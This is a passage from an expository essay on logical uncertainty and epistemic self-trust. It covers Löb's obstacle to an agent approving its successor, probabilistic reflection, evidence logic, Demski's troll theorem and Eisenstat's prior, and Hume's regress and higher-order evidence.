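Lucy can establish the first two steps by reading Lucy2's program. But Löb's theorem applies to any axioms that include PA's, so she can prove the third step for a particular action only if she can already prove that the action is good. The general argument requires the third step for every action Lucy2 might consider, including bad ones. If Lucy's axioms are consistent and describe the world correctly, she cannot prove that a bad action is good. She therefore cannot prove the conclusion, and she does not build Lucy2.

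Lucy could approve a successor with weaker axioms. If she reasons in ZFC, for example, she can prove that PA's theorems about numbers are true. But then each generation has to have weaker axioms than the last.

The same problem arises when Lucy thinks about other agents. If she learns that another machine, Kurt, has proved s from the same axioms, but does not know how, she cannot infer s. She could look for the proof herself, but this may take as long as it took Kurt. She also has trouble trusting her own future decisions. If an anvil is falling toward her, she cannot reason that she should dodge it because she will do good things later. Squark suggests that she could take an action if it is the first in a sequence she can prove to be good. That would make her dodge an anvil that interfered with her current plan, but would not give her a general reason to keep existing.

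A commenter on Squark's post asked why Lucy can't just assume that she is sane, as people do. Squark answered that Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from making this assumption. But an inductive agent could give the third step a credence of 0.99 without proving it, based on the kinds of evidence Paseau describes. The remaining difficulty is to find rules for credences that let an agent reason about its own credences without a similar paradox.

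### Probabilistic reflection

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI.) They replaced truth with probability. The agent's language contains a symbol P for its own credences, and those credences satisfy a reflection principle:

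If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent gives credence 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".

The sentence W, "my credence in W is less than 0.3", shows how this avoids the paradox. If the agent's credence in W were 0.2, it would be certain that its credence was less than 0.3, and therefore certain of W, so its credence would be 1. If its credence were 0.5, it would be certain that W was false, so its credence would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 0.3. The agent is then certain that its credence in W lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and it can be certain of even narrower ranges. But it is not certain whether its credence is below 0.3, and it assigns credence 0.3 to that possibility.

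Christiano and his colleagues proved that coherent credences satisfying this principle exist. An agent can therefore know its own credences almost exactly without contradiction, whereas no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own language. But no program can calculate coherent credences, because they would separate the sentences that PA proves from those it refutes, which no program can do. The researchers also did not show that an agent like Lucy could use the principle to approve a successor.

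The principle also does not guarantee that what the agent is certain of is true. Let V be the sentence "my credence in V is less than 1". If the agent's credence in V were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that fact, and therefore certain of V, which is a contradiction. Its credence in V must therefore be 1, which makes V false. Since the agent is certain of a false sentence, Lucy could not safely assume that whatever Lucy2 is certain of is true.

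### Evidence logic

Squark proposes a different way to assign probabilities, called evidence logic, which also works for inconsistent axioms. A proof of a sentence s counts as evidence for s, and a proof of not-s counts as evidence against it. Each candidate probability q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² for every proof of s and q² for every proof of not-s. A proof n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter proofs count more. The probability of s is the q with the lowest total weighted penalty. If several values tie, s gets a range of probabilities, and a sentence with no evidence on either side gets the whole range from 0 to 1.

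Suppose the axioms are inconsistent, the shortest proof of s is 10 bits long, and the shortest proof of not-s is 13 bits long. If we ignore longer proofs, the first has eight times the weight of the second, so the total penalty is lowest when the agent assigns s a probability of q = 8/9. In ordinary logic, however, these axioms would prove every statement, so the agent could learn nothing from them.

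Lucy's trust in Lucy2 depends on a further rule, under which evidence that s has a high probability is itself evidence for s. Lucy can prove, by reading Lucy2's program, that Lucy2 takes an action only if it has strong evidence that the action is good. So when Lucy2 takes an action, Lucy has evidence that "this action is good" has a high probability, and by the new rule she has evidence that the action is good. She has not proved that her axioms are sound, so Löb's theorem does not directly block the argument.

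A commenter objected that strong evidence of strong evidence for a claim need not be strong evidence for the claim. Squark replied that the strengths multiply, so evidence weakens with each level of indirection. For example, a proof that s has a probability of at least 0.9 is evidence of strength 0.9 for s. A proof that the statement "s has a probability of at least 0.9" itself has a probability of at least 0.9 is evidence of strength 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for s.

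Squark calls the argument about Lucy "very sketchy" and did not prove that it works. A follow-up post, *Logical thermodynamics*, identifies a more basic problem, which is that nothing in evidence logic appears to ensure that the probability of s equals the probability of "s and t" plus the probability of "s and not-t", as it should. The original system also gives probability 1 to the correct value of any digit of pi, however distant, because a proof exists, so it does not represent an agent that has yet to find the proof. *Logical thermodynamics* proposes a new version to fix both problems, but does not prove that the new version is well defined or that it solves Lucy's problem.

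Both versions count only proofs and evidence about probabilities, so neither treats a long search without a contradiction as evidence that the axioms are consistent. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so evidence logic can assign Con(PA) a high probability only through indirect evidence.

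## How correct proofs in an unlucky order can swing belief

The order in which an agent learns theorems can mislead it, even if its axioms are true and every proof it sees is correct. This can happen under the simplest proposal for learning from proofs. The agent starts with credences in the sentences of PA, including credences below 1 in theorems it has not yet proved, and conditions on each theorem when it sees a proof.

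Suppose the agent has not settled two sentences, A and B. It gives each a credence of 1/2 and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false gets 1/4. It then sees a proof that A implies B. In PA, this rules out only the combination in which A is true and B is false. The agent drops that combination and rescales the other three to 1/3 each. A is true in only one of them, so the agent's credence in A has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. (Everyday "if" sentences often mean more than this, and Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, describe how to learn from them as an open question.)

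The odds of A have gone from 1:1 to 1:2. If C and D also have credence 1/2 and are independent of everything else, proofs that A implies C and that A implies D each halve the odds again, lowering the credence in A to 1/5 and then to 1/9. Ten such implications would lower it from 1/2 to 1/1025. Implications from not-A raise the credence in A. Three of them would bring it from 1/9 back up to 1/2, and three more would raise it to 8/9.

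It is often right to lose confidence in a claim after learning what it implies, as when someone begins to doubt the axiom of choice because of the Banach–Tarski theorem. But suppose B is a theorem that the agent has yet to prove. Since PA proves B, it also proves "A implies B", even if A and B are unrelated. When the agent learns this implication, it becomes less sure of A for no good reason. If it later proves B, the two remaining combinations are equally probable, so its credence in A returns to 1/2. But by then it may have learned that A implies many other theorems it hasn't proved.

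### Demski's theorem

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, proved that every agent of this general kind is vulnerable. As he puts it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), someone who chooses the order of the theorems can drive the agent's beliefs up or down as far and as often as they like, while saying only true things. He calls such a person a troll. A simple version of the theorem, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any agent that meets four conditions:

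1. A program can calculate the agent's credences.
2. The credences obey the laws of probability as far as the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is concerned. The agent need not recognize any deeper consequences.
3. The agent gives credence 0 only to what that logic and the theorems it has learned rule out.
4. The agent learns a theorem by conditioning on it.

A troll can manipulate the agent's credence in any sentence that PA leaves undecided. The troll can do the same with a provable or refutable sentence until the agent has learned enough to settle it. So the agent may be nearly certain of a falsehood just before it sees the refutation.

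To lower the credence in A, the troll needs a theorem T whose credence, given A, is at most 1/2. Suppose there were no such theorem. Then every theorem would have a credence above 1/2, given A. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2. Calculating the agent's credences would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. A suitable T therefore exists. (If the program can only approximate the credences, the same argument works with any number slightly above 1/2.)

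The troll now shows the agent a proof that A implies T, which is a theorem because T is one. When the agent conditions on this proof, it rules out the cases in which A is true and T is false. These cases make up at least half of its credence in A and none of its credence in not-A, so the odds of A fall by at least half. The agent still meets the four conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the process. To raise the agent's credence in A, the troll does the same with not-A.

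In Demski's own version, the agent conditions on the fact that PA proves T. Its credences follow a logic called GLS, which includes the principle that whatever PA proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving this principle in general, but a designer can build it into the agent's credences. Demski hoped that this agent could plan how to respond to proofs it might find later, but he showed that a troll can manipulate it too, although the conditions that make a sentence vulnerable are slightly different.

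### An agent can do this to itself

In a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski shows that the troll can go through all the theorems of PA in any order, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and prove that A implies each one. If PA leaves A undecided, the agent's credence in A shrinks toward 0. The troll therefore doesn't have to search for theorems the agent finds improbable, which might take a great deal of computing power.

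Each proof multiplies the odds of A by the agent's credence in the new theorem, given A and the earlier theorems on the list. The product of these credences is the agent's credence, given A, that all the theorems listed so far are true. If the product never fell below some positive number, the agent would give positive credence to all the theorems of PA at once, which no computable distribution can do.

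Predicting the next theorem does not help the agent, even if it has much more computing power than the troll. To be unmoved by a proof that A implies T, it must already be almost sure of T, given A. To be unmoved by the whole list, it would have to be almost sure of all the remaining theorems together. It can defend itself by proving each T before the troll gets to it, but if it chooses what to prove by guessing the troll's next move, the troll still controls the order.

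Demski's main concern is the order in which an agent proves things for itself, rather than trolls. An agent that wants to know whether A is true will naturally work out what follows from A. If it spends a month on this and never looks at what follows from not-A, it may become nearly certain that A is false without having found anything wrong with A.

### How often an ordinary order would do damage

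Bayesians and their critics disagree about how serious this is when nobody is trying to mislead the agent. A Bayesian can say that the agent goes wrong because it misjudges its source. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and reveals only the heads. An observer who assumes that the results didn't affect which tosses were revealed will conclude that the coin is biased, while one who allowed from the start for biased selection can come to suspect that the tosses were selected. Similarly, an agent should allow that the theorems it sees may be a one-sided selection.

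Critics reply that extreme credences can arise without a troll. Suppose an agent gives ten independent statements a credence of 0.7 each, then conditions on the first implying the second, the second implying the third, and so on. Its credence in the last statement rises to 0.99988. With only three statements, it reaches 0.95. Everyday facts can form such chains, since, for example, if California is a US state in 2100, then the United States exists in 2100. An agent that starts with an independent credence of 0.98 in each and then notices the implication ends up with 0.9796 for California and 0.9996 for the United States. This one step is harmless, but a long chain would make the agent absurdly confident.

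The Bayesian can fairly answer that a chain is also a biased selection, because other statements would pull the credences back. But a balanced selection can still produce large swings. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each new theorem is an implication from A, which halves the odds of A, or from not-A, which doubles them. After 100 theorems, the chance that the odds are at least 1,000 to 1 for or against A is more than one in three.

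Real theorems would probably have smaller effects. The agent would also reverse many of the shifts when it settled the consequences it had derived, as it did when it proved B. So proofs in an ordinary order should do much less damage if the agent regularly settles those consequences. *Embedded Agency* observes that human mathematicians do not seem to have any special difficulty with mathematical uncertainty. One reason may be that a mathematician who hears that Goldbach's conjecture implies some unrelated theorem will ask whether the theorem can be proved without the conjecture.

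### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a way for the agent to take account of the order in which it learns theorems. His solution is a particular prior, meaning a set of starting credences, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The agent reasons as if the following process produced its theorems:

1. Assign every sentence some chance of being drawn, so that the chances sum to 1.
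2. Draw a sentence and write it at the top of a list.
3. Draw another. If it contradicts the list by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", throw it away and draw again. Otherwise, add it to the list.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

The agent's starting credence in a sentence is the probability that the sentence appears anywhere on the list. A program can calculate this probability to any desired accuracy, because after enough draws either the sentence or its negation has almost certainly appeared.

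Demski had already studied a similar process. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the agent learns things. When the agent sees its seventh theorem, it conditions on that sentence being seventh on the list, which is more specific than the sentence being true. This is still a Bayesian update, but Demski's theorem doesn't apply because the agent also conditions on the order.

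If the agent has not settled A, either A or not-A could be the next sentence on the list. Its credence in A is therefore at least the chance of drawing A and at most 1 minus the chance of drawing not-A.

For example, suppose A and not-A each have a 0.1 chance of being drawn. An endless series of other sentences, B₁, B₂ and so on, shares a chance of 0.4, and their negations share another 0.4. (Every other sentence must have some chance too, but we can ignore it if it is tiny.) By symmetry, the credence in A starts at 1/2. The agent then learns that A implies B₁, then that A implies B₂, and so on. A will now appear on the list if it comes up before not-A and before the negation of any of these Bs. These negations have a total chance of at most 0.5, so A comes up first with probability at least 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1/6. The credence in A never falls below this, however many implications the agent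 learns. If the agent had instead conditioned on each implication, treating the Bs as independent with credence 1/2, its credence in A would have gone to 0.

The agent's credences also settle in the long run. Suppose its theorems never decide A, and the chance of drawing either A or not-A is 1%. Some finite set of sentences includes both and leaves at most a 0.01% chance of drawing a sentence outside the set. The probability that A or not-A is drawn before any outside sentence is then at least 99%. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the agent eventually learns everything its theorems will ever reveal about how they are related. After that, new theorems can change its credence in A only slightly, because they matter only if an outside sentence is drawn before A and not-A.

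A larger set makes the remaining effect arbitrarily small. The agent's final credences therefore depend on which theorems it eventually learns, but not on the order in which it learns them. If it eventually learns every theorem of PA, its final credences are fully coherent with PA.

### What the prior gives up

Eisenstat's agent is stable partly because it learns so little from patterns. Even after a thousand implications from A in a row, it expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution as before. Checking Goldbach's conjecture for a million even numbers would give it essentially no reason to expect the next even number to pass. The prior also fits poorly with how people judge open problems. Many computer scientists doubt that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, partly because so many ways this could have been true have failed. It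 is hard to see how Eisenstat's agent could reason like this, because it does not treat theorems as gradually revealing a fixed mathematical reality.

The guarantee against large swings is also weak for most sentences. The chances sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. For nearly all the others, the bounds still allow the credence to swing from below 1% to above 99%. The guarantee cannot be equally strong for infinitely many similar sentences, such as one for each even number.

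Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let the agent learn general rules. The agent keeps a pool of programs, each of which reads the list so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a time limit. The agent draws a sentence and runs the programs on it and its negation. If the programs disagree about which can come next, the agent picks the sentence or its negation at random, favoring the side whose programs have more total weight, and drops the programs on the losing side. It also drops any program that runs out of time or rejects both. As the agent learns true theorems, programs with wrong rules should disappear from the pool.

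One possible rule is that the list cannot contain both "program t outputs s" and not-s. An agent that came to rely on this rule would have learned from experience to trust t, much as a person learns to trust a checker.

Appel gave only informal arguments that the method works, and found a gap. A sensible rule can lead to a list on which neither a sentence nor its negation is acceptable. The agent drops the rule at that point, so it may be nearly certain that a rule that has held so far will eventually fail. Appel suggested a possible repair but did not show that it solves the whole problem.

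### Whether an agent has to condition on proofs

Demski came to doubt that an agent should learn from proofs by conditioning. He had assumed that an agent can approve of its future reasoning only if its future credences match its present conditional credences. On this assumption, if the agent now gives A a credence of 0.3 conditional on seeing a certain proof, it should give A a credence of 0.3 after it sees the proof.

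*Questioning GLS-Coherence* replaces this with the weaker requirement that the agent defer to its future credences. If it learned today that its credence in A tomorrow would be 0.8, it would adopt 0.8 today. People defer to weather forecasts this way, even though few could say how a forecaster should respond to a particular barometer reading.

Deference implies conditioning if the agent knows exactly how its future self will respond to each proof. An agent with limited computing power usually does not know this, because its future self will do calculations it has not yet done. It can therefore trust a future self that learns from proofs in some other way, and make the same plans as that future self. This approach seems more promising than Eisenstat's prior for an agent that needs to learn from examples.

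## Whether doubt about one's own reasoning undermines everything

An agent that defers to its future credences assumes that its future self will reason well, and it can judge this only with its present reasoning. David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that such judgments lead to a regress, because every judgment about one's own reliability needs another to check it. He thought that anyone who followed the regress to its end would believe nothing.

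### Hume's regress

Hume starts from mathematics, where the rules are certain but people sometimes misapply them. He concludes that we should compare every result with our record of past mistakes, so even a proof gives us only a probability. He points out that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he goes over it, more so when his friends approve it, and most of all when the learned world does.

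He extends this to simple sums. A long addition consists of many additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. The inference is valid for credences, because if several claims each have credence 1, so does the claim that they are all true. But the uncertainty may come from somewhere other than the individual additions, since someone can be certain that 7 + 5 = 12 and still skip a line when adding up a page of figures.

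The regress then goes as follows:

1. A person solves a problem and is fairly confident of the answer.
2. They have made mistakes before, so they should correct this confidence by estimating how reliable they are.
3. That estimate also comes from a fallible mind, so they should correct it by estimating how reliable they are at making such estimates.
4. The same is true of every later estimate, without end.
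5. Each correction removes some of the original confidence, so in the end none is left.

Errors that accumulate from step to step do the most damage to long proofs, but this argument would apply equally to a one-line proof.

Hume did not think anyone ends up without beliefs. He held that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, and that after a round or two of self-examination our thoughts become too strained to affect what we believe. That may well be true of people, but it would not protect a reasoner that could keep examining itself without strain, so it matters whether the skeptical argument is correct.

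### A chain of doubts that settles above zero

The mistake is in the claim that the corrections leave nothing. Let p′ be the probability that one judgment in the series is right, and p the probability that the judgment below it is right. Suppose the lower judgment is right with probability a if the one above it is right, and with probability b if the one above it is wrong. Then

p = ap′ + b(1 − p′) = b + (a − b)p′

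Hume's argument leaves out b, the probability that someone who is wrong about their own reliability still gets the right answer. This can happen, just as a theorem can be true when its proof contains a mistake.

Take a = 0.99 and b = 0.04, and suppose that the agent stops at some level and treats the judgment there as certain. The judgment one level down is right with probability 0.99, and the next with probability 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9805. The probability is 0.92 after ten levels, 0.82 after fifty, and 0.80 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.8, because 0.8 is the solution of p = 0.04 + 0.95p.

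If b is 0, each level multiplies the probability by 0.99. The probability falls to 0.37 after a hundred levels, to less than 0.01 after five hundred, and to 0 in the limit. But b is 0 only if a single wrong judgment anywhere in the series guarantees a wrong answer.

In *Fading Foundations* (2017), the philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg argue that distant reasons matter less than near ones, and they have used this point to answer Hume. In the example, each level passes on only 95% of any change in the level above. Even if the agent had been certain that the top judgment was wrong, the probability a hundred levels down would still be about 0.80.

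A quicker argument also shows that something is wrong with the regress. An agent with credence 0.9 in a theorem has credence 0.1 in its negation. The same doubts about its reasoning apply to both, so if they removed all confidence, both credences would fall to 0, but the two must sum to 1. A defender can reply that Hume meant the agent would stop having credences at all, but repeatedly lowering a probability does not lead to that.

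Under the formula, though, the agent can still lose most of its confidence. In the limit, the odds that the original answer is right are b to 1 − a, which in the example is 0.04 to 0.01, or 4 to 1. If b were 0.001, the odds would be 1 to 10, and the agent's credence would settle at about 0.09.

The model also makes strong assumptions. It uses the same a and b at every level, although Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that this isn't essential. It assumes that each judgment depends only on the one directly above it, but an agent that uses one faulty memory throughout may go wrong at every level for the same reason. Finally, it assumes the agent knows a and b, but Hume could reply that these are estimates too, and just as open to doubt.

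Doubt about an estimate doesn't always lower it. Suppose an agent has solved 95 of 100 quadratic equations correctly and takes its reliability to be 0.95. If it then doubts this figure and thinks the true one is equally likely to be 0.90 or 1.00, its credence in its next answer is still 0.95. To lower that credence, it needs a reason to think the estimate is too high.

Peter Millican raises a more basic objection in *Hume's pivotal argument, and his supposed obligation of reason*. He denies that reason obliges us to keep repeating the check. This seems right when the agent has no further information about itself. If the agent discovers that it forgot to record some of its failures, it should revise the 0.95, but that is an ordinary response to new evidence and does not start a regress.

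### Evidence that one's reasoning was impaired

An agent can allow in advance for occasional mistakes, but it is harder to say what it should do when it learns that its reasoning was probably impaired on a particular occasion. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence because it concerns the reliability of one's own reasoning rather than the question one was reasoning about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses an example from David Christensen. A pilot calculates that she has more than enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she had planned on. She then notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair people's judgment without their noticing.

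Christensen thinks the pilot should become less confident that she has enough fuel, even if her calculation was correct and her oxygen level is normal. She has to "bracket" the calculation, which means setting her credence without relying on it. Someone on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would have no reason to do this, because the altitude is evidence only about the pilot.

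One argument for this view is that if the pilot stayed confident, she would have to believe both that her mind may not have been working properly and that it gave her the right answer. So either she was lucky, or she wasn't impaired. If she concludes that she wasn't impaired, she is using the doubtful calculation as evidence of its own reliability. If she did this on every flight, she could credit herself with a perfect record without ever checking an answer.

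Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any general rule can require the pilot to lower her credence. Suppose a rule tells agents to trust their conclusions less when they have evidence of impairment. An agent could then get evidence that it applies that rule badly. It would need a second rule to decide whether to follow the first, and it could get evidence against the second too. A single rule meant to cover every case would have to cover evidence against itself, and could then require incompatible things. Lasonen-Aarnio can still criticize a pilot who ignores the altimeter, because someone with that habit will eventually run out of fuel. But she separates whether a person has good habits from whether their evidence supports a particular belief.

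Michael Titelbaum defends a correct reasoner more directly. He starts from a principle that many of his opponents accept, that it is never rational to hold a belief while believing that it is irrational to hold it. Suppose a situation required a belief but also made it rational to think, falsely, that the belief was forbidden. A person who kept the belief would violate the principle, and a person who dropped it would lack a belief that the situation required. Titelbaum denies that the requirements of rationality can conflict in this way. He concludes that false beliefs about what rationality requires are never rational. So if the pilot's readings support her conclusion, the altimeter cannot make it rational for her to believe that they don't.

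But the pilot only needs to be unsure whether her readings support the conclusion, and being unsure is not a false belief. An inductive agent holds its beliefs in degrees, so it can lower its credence without denying that the calculation was correct.

Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz want a position that gives some credit to the person who reasoned well. In their example, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each had credence 0.6 in their own conclusion, Anton's better reasoning would make no difference. Sliwa and Horowitz hold that both should have credence 0.6 in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. The encyclopedia entry points out that Ana cannot follow this advice, because she doesn't know that she made the mistake. Their proposal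 may be a fair way to assess Anton and Ana afterward, but an agent deciding what to do next needs a procedure it can carry out, and Christensen's view is more useful for that purpose.

### Why theorems are the hardest case

A cloth that looks red is less likely to be red if a red lamp is shining on it. Learning about the lamp weakens the connection between how the cloth looks and what color it is. Learning about a mathematician's state of mind cannot weaken the connection between axioms and a theorem. If the axioms imply the theorem, then the axioms together with "someone drugged my coffee" imply it too. In standard probability theory, the theorem has probability 1 given the axioms, whatever else the agent learns.

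Followers of Titelbaum can therefore say that a mathematician with a correct proof still has conclusive evidence after hearing about the drug. Christensen, by contrast, thinks that even an agent that had recognized every logical truth should become less sure of a theorem on learning that a drug had probably distorted its reasoning. Becoming less sure would violate the laws of probability, but staying certain would mean ignoring good evidence about itself. He concludes that no response satisfies every ideal of rationality.

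An agent that isn't logically omniscient can avoid this problem by treating "I seemed to find a proof" as its evidence. Suppose the mathematician, with a clear head, judges proofs as well as the referees in the earlier example, so finding one raises her credence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.94. On the drug, she still finds a convincing proof for 80% of the true claims she tries to prove, but also for 60% of the false ones instead of 5%. If she were certain the drug had affected her, her credence would rise only to 0.57. If she thinks there is an even chance that it did, she should expect to find convincing proofs for 32.5% of the false claims she tries to prove, so her credence should be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.325), or about 0.71.

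One could object that she has the proof in front of her and understands it, unlike someone who has merely read a report that a proof exists. She can check it again, but if the drug made her overlook a gap the first time, it may well make her overlook it again. It would help more to wait until the drug wears off, or to give the proof to someone who drank tea. If they find no gap, her confidence should return, even though the axioms imply exactly what they did before.

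### Correcting for a known bias

Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposes a more exact rule. It uses a person's calibration curve, which gives, for each level of confidence, the probability that a claim is true when the person has that much confidence in it. Psychologists have measured such curves and found, for example, that eyewitnesses who are very confident tend to be too confident. Where Cr is the agent's credence and Pr is objective probability, Roush's rule is

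Cr(q | Cr(q) = x and Pr(q | Cr(q) = x) = y) = y

If claims that an agent gives credence 0.95 have an 80% chance of being true, it should lower its credence in such a claim to 0.80. An agent that is usually underconfident should raise its credence instead. The original reasoning still matters, because it determines the initial credence that the agent corrects.

The rule also avoids a puzzle about how an agent can coherently state self-doubt. An agent that knows it has credence 0.99 in q can assign at most 0.01 credence to "I am very confident of q, but q is false", so it seems unable to acknowledge that it is badly overconfident. Roush separates the agent's credence from the objective probability, so an agent that is not quite certain of its own credences can coherently suspect that its credence in q is far from the objective probability.

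Roush derives the rule from the laws of probability and the principle that credences should match known objective probabilities. This is a problem for theorems because the laws of probability already fix the agent's credence in every theorem at 1, and the objective probability is also 1. To use the rule on a theorem, the agent has to replace the objective probability with a frequency, such as how often similar claims have turned out to be true, and decide which claims count as similar. The mathematician would get one figure from everything she has proved and a much lower one from what she proved after drinking drugged coffee.

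She should also apply the correction only once. Suppose her record shows that claims she originally gave 0.95 are true 80% of the time, and claims she originally gave 0.80 are true 70% of the time. If she corrects 0.95 to 0.80 and then corrects that to 0.70, she corrects the same bias twice. Repeating this would produce something like Hume's regress, and would be the same mistake as subtracting the weight of a container twice.

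### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Sometimes an agent's conclusion is itself a reason to distrust the reasoning that led to it. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) discusses an example. In a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations of matter should occasionally produce a complete brain, with false memories of a life it never had. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), if the universe lasted much longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁶ years and these fluctuations continued, Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber observers who evolved on planets.

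Suppose an astronomer's data lead her to a theory which implies that nearly all observers with exactly her experiences and memories are random fluctuations. She is then probably one too, so her memories of physics lectures and telescope readings probably came about by chance and give her no reason to believe the theory. Carroll, following the philosopher David Albert, calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that it could be true but nobody could have good reason to believe it.

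Looking through the telescope again a second later and finding the sky still there would not settle whether it was a momentary fluctuation. Most observers who remember making this check would be fluctuations that came into existence with the memory already in place.

Carroll recommends giving such theories a prior credence of zero or very close to it. He admits that this is partly a pragmatic choice, because no observation shows that the theories are false. A credence very close to zero is the better option for an inductive agent, since no evidence could raise a credence of exactly zero.

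Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but thinks Bayes' rule is enough to reject them. Most experiences that random fluctuations could produce are jumbled, but ours are orderly. Suppose that only one in a thousand possible experiences is orderly, that Boltzmann brains have all of them equally often, and that evolved observers have only orderly ones. An orderly experience is then about a thousand times more probable on a theory without Boltzmann brains. Even if the theory with Boltzmann brains was initially a hundred times more credible because it is simpler, it ends up ten times less credible.

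Page assumes that observers should treat their experience as a random sample from all the experiences a theory predicts. Carroll disagrees, and reports an objection from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If they exist, almost every intelligent being in the solar system is one of them, so the fact that we are human would be strong evidence that they don't exist, even if we had never looked at Jupiter. Carroll prefers to compare observers who have exactly the same data, which removes the advantage that orderly experiences have in Page's calculation.

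Page's calculation requires only one present experience, so it does not depend on whether the astronomer's memories are accurate. But it does require her to reason correctly about probabilities, which a random brain might be unable to do. The calculation is therefore a better response to doubt about memory than to doubt about reasoning.

The same kind of instability can arise in mathematics. Suppose an agent does a long calculation and concludes that its long calculations are worthless. If the conclusion is right, the agent has no reason to believe it. It may then seem that the agent should go back to trusting its calculations, but that would lead it to accept the conclusion again.

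The agent can break this cycle by treating the conclusion as an observation instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose it starts with credence 0.95 that its long calculations are reliable. If they are, it would reach this conclusion only by a rare mistake, with probability 0.01. If they are worthless, it would reach it with probability 0.5, as if by coin toss. By Bayes' rule, its credence that they are reliable falls to 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.025), or about 0.28, and stays there. The agent avoids the outcome Hume imagined, in which reason and the skeptic's case against it weaken each other until both vanish, but only because it trusts a short calculation with Bayes' rule.

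### The tortoise and the adoption problem

It is natural to ask whether the agent could doubt Bayes' rule too, along with the rules of logic. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts two statements:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal, and challenges Achilles to make it do so. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs it to accept that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true. The tortoise accepts that too, and the list of premises grows without end.

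Achilles' mistake is to offer the tortoise another premise when it lacks the habit of drawing conclusions. A formal system has both axioms and rules for the same reason. If a program contained all the axioms of PA but no instructions for deriving anything, adding a sentence that described the rules would lengthen its list of sentences but still not enable it to derive anything.

Saul Kripke used a similar example in lectures in the 1970s, about a man who has never inferred a particular case from a general statement. The man believes that all ravens are black, but he cannot conclude that a raven locked in a dark room is black. Kripke tells him that every general statement implies each of its cases, and he believes this too. But this is another general statement, so he cannot apply it to the statement about ravens without already being able to infer a particular case from a general statement.

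Romina Padró, who developed Kripke's argument in her 2015 dissertation, named this the adoption problem. A person who doesn't already reason by certain basic rules cannot adopt them by deciding to accept them, because acting on that decision requires the rules themselves. Modus ponens, which takes us from P and "if P then Q" to Q, is one such rule. To follow the instruction "if you have P and 'if P then Q', conclude Q", one has to use modus ponens.

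This limits only what an agent can do by accepting statements. The man might still pick up the habit through practice, much as children do, and a programmer can add a rule of inference to a program. The problem also affects only a few rules. For example, an intuitionist can already apply general principles to particular cases, so if she came to believe that every statement is either true or false, she could start using this principle in her proofs right away.

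### Revising logic by means of logic

Quine's holism allows observations to count against logic in principle, and Putnam once suggested that quantum mechanics gives us reason to drop the distributive law. This law takes us from "A, and either B or C" to "either A and B, or A and C". A standard objection is that any argument for such a change must itself use logic. To reject the law because it leads to a false prediction, one has to derive the prediction, notice that it conflicts with what was observed, and infer that at least one assumption is false.

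That objection shows that nobody can revise all of logic at once, but it leaves room for smaller changes. For example, an agent might wonder whether to become an intuitionist. Classical mathematicians accept every rule that intuitionists accept, and some additional ones. The agent can therefore use only the shared rules while it considers whether to keep the additional ones, and neither side can accuse it of assuming the answer.

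An argument can also use a rule to discredit it. Russell used Frege's own logic to derive a contradiction in Frege's theory of sets. Frege could not dismiss the result for relying on principles now in doubt, because they were his principles. But he could not tell from the contradiction alone which of them to give up, and he needed some logic to work that out.

Even modus ponens has critics, including Vann McGee, who gave a well-known counterexample in 1985 based on the American presidential election of 1980. Polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who knew this had good reason to believe both that a Republican would win and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. By modus ponens, they should have believed that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, even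 though Carter was far more likely to win than Anderson.

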